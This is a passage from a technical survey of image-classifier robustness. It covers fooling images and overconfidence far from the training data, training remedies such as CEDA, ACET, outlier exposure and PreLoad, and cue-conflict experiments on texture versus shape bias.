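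Both teams' data fit the view that some fooling images contain cues that people can see but would not normally consider enough to identify an object. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A standard classifier cannot express this difference because it has to choose a label.

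It is less clear what the results imply about human vision. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. One of their experiments used images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The comparison is uneven, however, because the search selected images for their effect on networks, and nobody ran an equivalent search on people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also raises the question of whether people would use the networks' features to categorise things even if they could recognise them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of shared sensitivity, but in slightly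 altered photographs, so it does not settle how people interpret fooling images.

### Training a network to reject fooling images

An obvious remedy is to include fooling images in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns that fooled a network, added them to the training set as an extra class, and trained a new network on the result. They then repeated the search, looking for patterns that the new network assigned to one of the original classes with high confidence.

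On MNIST, researchers trained 15 networks in sequence, each after the first on data that included patterns that had fooled its predecessors. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. The fifteenth network still classified newly found fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.52% on the fourth network and 76.13% on the seventh, but recovered on the next network each time. Accuracy on real digits stayed about the same throughout.

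The ImageNet result was better. The team added 9,000 patterns, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class, because a smaller number had not helped. After retraining, the median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs was still 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the new network 70 images from Picbreeder that people could recognise, and it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. It had apparently learned to detect the visual style of CPPNs, whether or not the picture showed anything. This helps to explain why the same search had so much trouble finding new patterns. Static made by one of the other searches does not have that style, so there is no reason to expect the network to be protected against it.

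### Transformers, CLIP and adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The team also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF. It starts with a black image and repeatedly gives a random value to one colour channel of a random pixel, keeping the change if the confidence in the target class rises. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

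| Search | Attempts per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Evolved patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Evolved pixels | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Evolved pixels | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The transformer was by far the easiest to fool with evolved pixels. With the settings that had mostly failed on AlexNet, the search reached a median confidence of 95.1%. The experiment included only one transformer, so it can't show whether the cause is the network's design or its training.

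SPOOF left almost the whole image black, changing on average between about 1% and 4% of the pixels. Mean confidence was lower than the median for AlexNet (75.4%) and ResNet-50 (79.5%) because confidence stayed much lower for some classes than for others. For ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%.

Gupta and colleagues also added a class for fooling images, but they retrained only the last layer of each network, a weaker remedy than Nguyen and colleagues' full retraining. The extra class stopped the pixel search on ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF still reached at least 97% on all three networks, although it had three times as many attempts as before.

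Fooling images also exist for models without a fixed list of classes. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It turns each of them into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A perfect match would score 1, but real photographs with suitable captions score only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might score higher, and for many captions at once. They searched for the image $x$ that solves

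$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k)$$

where $s(x, c_k)$ is the score of the image with caption $c_k$. Each step improves the worst of the scores, so the search can't succeed by matching a few captions very well and neglecting the rest.

CLIP gave one meaningless image a score of about 0.54 with each of the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. Another image, made for the names of 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. If someone added such an image to a database that people search with CLIP, it could come first for all 25 names.

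Unlike a plain classifier, CLIP can label static as static if the tester supplies a caption for it. An ordinary noise image scored 0.28 with the caption "Random noise image" and at most 0.18 with any of the painting titles. Adding this caption would not have exposed the fooling image, which scored 0.24 with it, less than half its score with the titles.

Freiberger and colleagues found the same weakness in BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of this kind. Shifting CLIP's image and caption embeddings closer together was a partial remedy. The existing fooling image then outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, but a new search against the adjusted model produced one that outscored 63.2%.

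Adversarial training, the usual defence against tiny changes to photographs, teaches a network to keep its answer when an attacker makes them. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether it also helps against large changes. His search starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and alters it by as much as required without changing the network's label. On CIFAR-10, the photographs turned into coloured noise, and the networks stayed about 100% confident in the original class. A network with adversarial training, which classified 45% of pictures correctly under an ordinary attack, was no harder to fool in this way.

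The search evidently preserves some of the original object in these images. A second network, not used in the search, recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures, but only about 15% of the original photographs when Borji added the same amount of random noise to them. His pilot study had only five people, so it is uncertain how much of the object a person could make out.

Detectors based on confidence caught none of the altered images. A detector that compares a network's internal features with those of its training pictures caught all of them, until Borji adapted the search to evade it too.

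## Why is confidence high on unfamiliar images, and can training lower it?

A classifier estimates how probable each class is for a given image, $p(\text{class} \mid \text{image})$. Rejecting static requires an estimate of $p(\text{image})$, how common such an image is among those the classifier is meant to handle, which ordinary training does not provide.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a particular pattern of static has a probability of $10^{-50}$ among pictures of cats and $10^{-52}$ among pictures of dogs. Bayes' rule then gives

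$$p(\text{cat} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{10^{-50}}{10^{-50} + 10^{-52}} \approx 99\%$$

The static is extremely improbable as a picture of either animal, but it is a hundred times more probable as a cat than as a dog. A cat-and-dog classifier is built on the assumption that every image shows one or the other, so the tiny size of both probabilities cancels out, and even a perfect classifier would be confident that this image shows a cat.

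Training corrects a classifier's answers only on images like those in the training data. Its answers to other images depend on how the function it learned happens to extend beyond that data.

### Scores that grow along a line

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed high confidence on static to linearity. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a version of this explanation holds for ReLU networks, which include many of the convolutional networks in this field. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

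For any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each class score is an affine function of the pixels, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with flat sides and no dents.

Now multiply every pixel value of an image $x$ by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The input moves in a straight line away from the point where all values are zero. A straight line that leaves a region without dents can't re-enter it, and the number of regions is finite, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score of class $k$ is

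$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $s_k$ outgrows all the others, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

If two classes have constants $a_k$ of zero and their scores differ by 0.1 on an input, softmax gives the leading class a confidence of $1/(1 + e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%. Multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the pattern in the image the same. If the input also stays in the same region, multiplying it by 10 increases the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73.1%, and multiplying it by 50 increases the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

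The theorem holds for almost any starting image, except in directions where two classes tie for the fastest growth. It requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Dividing the scores by a constant before softmax, as ODIN does, can't prevent this. If the constant is 1,000, the input has to go about 1,000 times further to reach the same confidence. Adding an ordinary extra class for "none of these" doesn't guarantee prevention either, since its score is also a weighted sum and another class's score may grow faster.

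RBF networks, by contrast, become less confident far from the training pictures, which fits their success on static in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. Each class score is a sum of terms of the form $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the input to one of the training pictures. Far from all the training pictures, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from certain network designs, not from softmax itself.

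Many newer networks also fall outside the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output separately for each input, keeps the class scores within fixed limits. Transformers generally use layer normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, does not limit the scores in this way, because it takes its scale from the training data.

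Limited scores can still produce high confidence. With 1,000 classes, a score 14 higher than every other class's is enough for 99.9% confidence. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation but was still the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three networks to fool with evolved pixels.

### What happens within the range of real images

Pixel values have fixed limits, usually rescaled to 0 and 1, so an image can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. In uniform noise, the brightest pixel is already close to 1, so multiplying it by almost any number above 1 takes it out of range.

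To measure how far out of range an input had to go, they looked for the smallest multiplier that produced 99.9% confidence on each of 10,000 uniform noise images. The median multiplier was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit.

The team then projected the enlarged inputs back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to exactly 1. The networks remained more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at their maximum, so a typical image is nearly white with scattered darker specks. The theorem does not predict this result, because the projection takes the image off the straight line. The images were valid but had no content, and the team found them by adjusting only one number.

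### Why estimating p(image) did not solve the problem

One remedy is to train a second model that estimates $p(\text{image})$ and to reject any image with a low value. Researchers proposed this as early as 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images and can produce new ones. Most of the experiments used Glow, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers by reversible steps and can calculate the image's probability density exactly.

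They report this density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value. A lower number means a higher density.

| Image | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| Solid mid-grey frame | 0.59 |
| Random noise | 15.77 |

The model gave random noise a very low density, as hoped. But it gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of picture it was trained on, and a blank grey frame a higher density than either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference between 3.46 and 2.39 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house number was therefore about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

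Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave MNIST digits a higher density than clothing, and two other kinds of generative model made the same mistakes. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. But Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density than house numbers.

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still assign higher density to other data. Suppose the training values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model has learned exactly this curve. The logarithm of the density at $x$ is then a constant minus $x^2/8$. For the training values, $x^2$ averages 4, so the average deduction is 0.5. For values with the same centre but a standard deviation of 1, the average deduction is 0.125, and for a value of exactly 0 there is none.

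SVHN has roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10, but its variance is between 11% and 21% lower in the three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula that predicts SVHN's higher density from these differences alone. As a check, they moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, and the density of both increased. The derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow, so it may not fully explain why the other kinds of model also fail.

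A grey frame can have a high density under the model even if the model would rarely generate one. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre when an image has thousands of colour values. For the same reason, almost no ordinary picture has all its values near mid-grey at once. A detector that rejects only low-density images will wrongly accept the grey frame, which is one of the simplest null images.

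### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues instead changed how the classifier itself learns. Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for being confident about them. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\log \max_k p_k(z)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers on labelled pictures, $z$ is a noise image and $p_k(z)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The second term is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise. It is lowest when every class gets the same probability.

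Half of the noise images were uniform noise, and the other half were training pictures with shuffled pixels. The team blurred both kinds and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Noise images made up half of every training batch.

Low confidence at a sample of noise images might not extend to similar images between them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, and trains on that version:

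$$\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \log \max_k p_k(u)$$

The condition under the first "max" allows each colour value to change by up to 0.3, almost a third of the full range. The search followed the gradient for 40 steps during training and 200 in the final test, which made the final test harder than anything in training.

The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

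| Images shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise tuned to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA and ACET both removed the high confidence on plain noise without making the network less accurate. The error rate on test pictures was 8.87% with either ordinary training or CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. But a short search near the noise images almost always found images on which the CEDA network was still highly confident. Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained network had the same weakness.

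For networks trained on CIFAR-10, neither CEDA nor ACET made any real difference to confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show things outside the networks' categories. CIFAR-100 pictures have the same edges, textures and lighting as CIFAR-10 pictures, and blurred noise has none of these, so a network can learn to recognise the noise without learning anything about unfamiliar animals. Networks trained on house numbers improved much more, with average confidence on classroom photographs falling from 72.2% to 36.4% with CEDA and 14.8% with ACET. The benefit seems to depend on how different the unfamiliar pictures look from the familiar ones.

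For MNIST, ACET lowered average confidence on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of the remaining confidence was reasonable, because an "o" can look exactly like a 0 and an "i" like a 1.

ACET also unexpectedly lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which it had never used in training. Average confidence on altered CIFAR-10 test pictures fell from 100% to 63.3%, though the confidence detector still accepted 59% of them. The alterations were fairly large, changing each colour value by up to a tenth of its full range.

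### Noise of one kind and noise of another

The tuned noise in Hein and colleagues' test came from the same recipe and range of alterations as the training images. Their multiplication test is a partial check on other images. After ACET training, the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training could raise the multiplier needed but, as the theorem requires, could not eliminate the high confidence.

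When the team clipped the enlarged noise to the valid pixel range, the MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks trained with ACET were never more than 95% confident. The CIFAR-10 network exceeded 95% confidence on 3.4% of the images, and the SVHN network did so on 50.2%. The typical multiplier for the SVHN noise was 49.8, so clipping set about 98% of the colour values to their maximum and left the images almost white. The same network's average confidence was only 10.0% on noise generated the same way as its training noise.

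Networks that have to recognise objects through noise have a similar problem. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with uniform noise recognised objects through that noise better than people did. Another ResNet-50 was trained on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Its accuracy on photographs with uniform noise was no better than chance, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The experiment shows how narrowly a network can adapt to the statistics of one kind of noise, but it's only indirect evidence about null images because it measured accuracy on noisy objects, not confidence on pure static.

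Training on a mix of many kinds of noise may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) added a "random-noise" class to a small CIFAR-10 network. With a single kind of noise, accuracy on ordinary test pictures usually rose slightly, and the gain tended to be larger when there were fewer training pictures. The network mistook real pictures for noise at most about five times in 10,000. But accuracy fell when the extra class combined Gaussian noise of different brightness, contrast and coarseness, and also when the training data included frames of solid colour.

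Fan and Yezzi suggest that mixed noise forms several separate clusters, which are harder to put in a single class. They argue that solid colours are difficult because these images form a thin set that runs through the space of images. They did not measure how well the network rejected noise, so their experiment provides more evidence about the drawbacks of noise training than about its benefits.

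### Training on photographs of other things

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with a large, varied collection of real pictures that show none of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method at about the same time as CEDA. For each outside picture, they add the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

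With ten classes at 10% each, the penalty is 2.30, its lowest value. If one class gets 91% and the other nine get 1% each, it rises to 4.15. For image classifiers, the team gave this penalty half the weight of the usual one so that accuracy on familiar pictures would hardly change.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" took networks already trained to classify CIFAR pictures and trained them for ten more passes, adding pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removing any that were also in the CIFAR collections. The tests used other collections, including photographs of scenes, textures and several kinds of noise.

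The plain confidence detector's average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100. For a network that classifies 365 kinds of scene, AUROC rose from 66.5% to 90.6% after exposure to pictures from about 21,000 other ImageNet classes.

Such a broad web collection probably contains rooms and landscapes much like those in the test photographs, so part of the gain may come from training on similar images. That can't explain all of it, because a house-number classifier also became better at detecting emojis and pure noise after exposure to ordinary photographs. Its AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 98.2% to 100%.

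When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar pictures with added noise as the outside examples, the network quickly learned to recognise the noise but became no better at detecting anything else. Artificial pictures from a generative model helped only a little, raising the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real outside pictures raised it to 97.2%.

The variety of the outside pictures mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when its outside pictures came from only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the outside pictures from ten to 30 helped, but adding more made almost no difference. A sample of 50,000 web pictures worked nearly as well as the full collection. Li and colleagues' extra class was similarly limited because it was trained on only two kinds of object.

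A network can get better at detecting hard outside pictures, such as fur seals and donuts, while getting slightly worse at detecting easy ones, such as static. This happened when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight in training to the outside pictures that were most difficult to detect.

Outlier exposure can partly improve generative models too. PixelCNN++, which estimates the density of an image pixel by pixel, usually gave house numbers a higher density than its CIFAR-10 training pictures, so its AUROC for telling them apart was only 15.8%. After a little training to give pictures from outside the training data a lower density, this rose to 75.8%. The original model separated Gaussian noise perfectly but did worse than guessing on noise with only two possible values, scoring 44.2%. Outlier exposure with photographs raised that score to only 56.5%.

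A later variant also addresses confidence on familiar pictures. Networks are usually more confident than accurate, so Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, penalise any difference between a network's average confidence on its training pictures and its accuracy on them. On outside pictures, they first penalised only the largest class probability, but lowering one class's probability often raised another's in the next round of training. They therefore penalise every class's distance from an equal share, and they report better detection than with the original method. CEDA also penalises only the largest probability, yet its confidence on noise fell to the minimum of 10%, so this difficulty may arise mainly with more varied images.

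### An extra class with a guarantee

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on outside pictures but leaves the ReLU theorem in force. Rashid and colleagues overcome this with an extra class whose score grows faster than any other. In an ordinary network, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of internal features, $w_k \cdot G(x) + b_k$. Their method, PreLoad, squares the features for the extra class and allows only positive weights:

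$$z_{\text{extra}} = w_{\text{extra}} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{\text{extra}}$$

Suppose a network has one feature, and it scores an ordinary class at 3 times the feature and an extra class at 0.1 times the feature's square. When the feature is 10, the ordinary class scores higher, 30 to 10, but when the feature is 100, the extra class scores higher, 1,000 to 300. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost any line away from the data, under much the same conditions as the original theorem.

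To test this, they multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, either in the ordinary way or with outlier exposure, accepted all of it as familiar, while PreLoad accepted none. An extra class without the squares had an average false-positive rate of 20%, with an error margin of 20 points over five runs. One run that accepted everything and four that accepted nothing would give exactly these figures, so whether an ordinary extra class works or fails completely may depend on chance.

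No image file can contain noise multiplied by 10,000, so results on valid images matter more in practice. The table gives average false-positive rates over six outside collections, two of which are noise. All the networks were trained from scratch. The methods that add extra classes or use outlier exposure trained with 300,000 random web pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 77.2% |
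| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Extra class without squares | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% |

On these images, squaring the features made no clear difference. The improvement came from training an extra class on real pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, had found that an extra class did worse than spreading the probability evenly over the existing classes. The two teams used different training procedures and test collections, so it isn't clear which choice is better in general.

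Rashid and colleagues also tested DDU, which estimates the density of the network's internal features instead of the pixels. It rejected all the noise multiplied by 10,000, but its false-positive rate on the six valid collections was 38.0% for CIFAR-10. For MNIST the rate was 47.7%, compared with 10.9% for ordinary training. DDU's success on extreme noise evidently does not ensure that it works on images closer to the training data.

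A network trained with an extra class can also be overconfident that a degraded picture shows a familiar object. The team measured how closely each network's confidence matched its accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. As the damage increased, outlier exposure gave the closest match, and the extra class without squares was among the worst.

Large networks are expensive to train from scratch, so their users usually adjust an existing one. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, protection added this way was weaker. When they added PreLoad to a trained network and continued training for ten passes, the false-positive rate was 12.0% for CIFAR-10, twice the rate with training from scratch, and 39.5% for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure also did worse when added later, with rates of 20.0% and 70.6%. These were small convolutional networks, but an experiment on larger pretrained ones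 also suggests that protection added later is weak. Gupta and colleagues added an extra class by retraining only the last layer, and this did not stop SPOOF.

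## What do texture and shape probes show about what a classifier has learned?

The evolved patterns with rows of repeated buttons suggested that AlexNet could recognise a class from small features without their usual arrangement. Cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, test this by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. Early results led many researchers to conclude that image classifiers rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Later experiments revealed faults in the images and the score, and support only part of that conclusion.

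### Making a cue-conflict image

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the set of images that most later work uses. The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 texture images, three per category. The texture images for animals were usually patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects were often pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The team kept only images that all four networks in the main experiment classified correctly.

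They then combined the two kinds of image by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a picture step by step until two measurements inside a trained network reach their targets. The first is the response of each feature at each position, which has to match the object photograph. The second has to match the texture image:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here $F_i(p)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $p$, so $G_{ij}$ is large if features $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together. The sum runs over all positions, so shuffling them doesn't change it.

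Geirhos and colleagues made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so the other 1,200 had conflicting cues.

### The shape-bias score

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture.

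Suppose a network names the shape class for 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture class for 600, and something else for the other 420. Its shape bias is 180/780, or 23%, because answers that match neither cue do not count. A second network that names the shape for 18 images and the texture for 60 also scores 23%, although it names neither class for 1,122 of the images. If the first network's texture answers fell from 600 to 180 and its shape answers stayed the same, its shape bias would rise to 50%, even though it had become no better at recognising shapes.

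Networks often give answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and allowed any of the 1,000 classes as an answer. On average, the networks named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. When the researchers counted only a short list of classes, as is usual, the averages rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. From these averages, the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, for the same networks and images.

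### People and networks in the original experiment

Geirhos and colleagues showed the images to ten people for a fraction of a second each. A burst of noise followed each image to limit further visual processing, and the participants then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, while for the convolutional networks it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most probable classes was a kind of cat.

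The researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture category. These participants still showed a substantial shape bias, so people seem to find it hard to disregard shape even when they try.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks' texture bias came from the training pictures rather than the design of convolutional networks. To test this, they gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. The team used different style-transfer algorithms for the training pictures and the cue-conflict images, which makes it less likely that the network had merely adapted to one algorithm's artefacts.

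The stylised training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary photographs alone, raised it to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised pictures was better than a standard one at recognising objects through noise, low contrast and most other distortions, the exception being blur. It had seen none of these distortions in training.

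### Recognising objects from small patches

Texture could only become so important if it were enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested whether small features are enough by building a network that cannot use anything else. Their BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, looks at each small patch of the picture separately, scores it for every class and averages the scores:

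$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_k \cdot g(x_n)$$

In this formula, $x_n$ is one of $N$ overlapping patches, $g(x_n)$ is a list of 2,048 features computed from that patch alone, and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. Because the formula averages over the patches, their positions make no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

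BagNets still did well on ImageNet. A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, had the correct class among its five most probable answers for 87.6% of test photographs. A standard ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on this measure, called top-5 accuracy. Patches of 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, and Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for patches of nine pixels.

Because the scores simply add up, Brendel and Bethge could find the patches that counted most towards each class. For the tench, a fish, these patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up a tench for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so T-shirts with writing on them could also score highly for that class.

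BagNets rely on cues that stylised pictures lack. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested networks on Stylized-ImageNet, a BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Stylised training evidently forces a network to combine information over larger areas.

BagNets show that small features are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but other networks may also use larger ones. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for signs of the same strategy in standard networks. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves the sums $G_{ij}$ but not the positions of features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled objects are hard for people to recognise.

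In another test, they blanked out patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up separate pieces of evidence, the combined effect equals the sum of the individual effects. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks such as ResNet-152 matched it less closely. The strongest evidence that a standard network works like a BagNet therefore comes from VGG-16, which also had the lowest shape bias of the four networks in the cue-conflict experiment.

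### What else the texture cue contains

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict experiment does not isolate texture, because style transfer also copies the texture image's colours and pieces of its contours. In one example, a boat is filled with "chair texture" that contains visible parts of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair leg.

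A second objection is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network gathers evidence from the whole picture, so the texture class benefits from covering more of it. A third objection is that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, provide evidence for the objection about the background. They tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from everything outside the object. The object's shape was unchanged, but shape bias, corrected for accuracy, rose substantially across a broad range of networks. Standard networks gained about as much from this change to the test images as they would have from stylised training.

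Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2018. As a check on style transfer, they filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and the networks preferred texture less strongly. They gave these results less weight because a filled silhouette also doesn't separate texture from shape cleanly.

Kim and colleagues found that people often cannot identify the texture in cue-conflict images. They asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture class and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This casts doubt on the comparison between people and networks, because people may have favoured shape partly because they could not recognise the texture. The finding cannot explain why the networks preferred texture, though, and it suggests that the images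 were less likely to be biased towards texture in every respect.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one feature of an ordinary photograph, instead of putting features in conflict, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid of square tiles and shuffle them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts intact, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up many of those parts. To weaken texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while mostly preserving edges. To remove colour, they convert the picture to grey.

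They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of words instead of icons or pressed an extra button for "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
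|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

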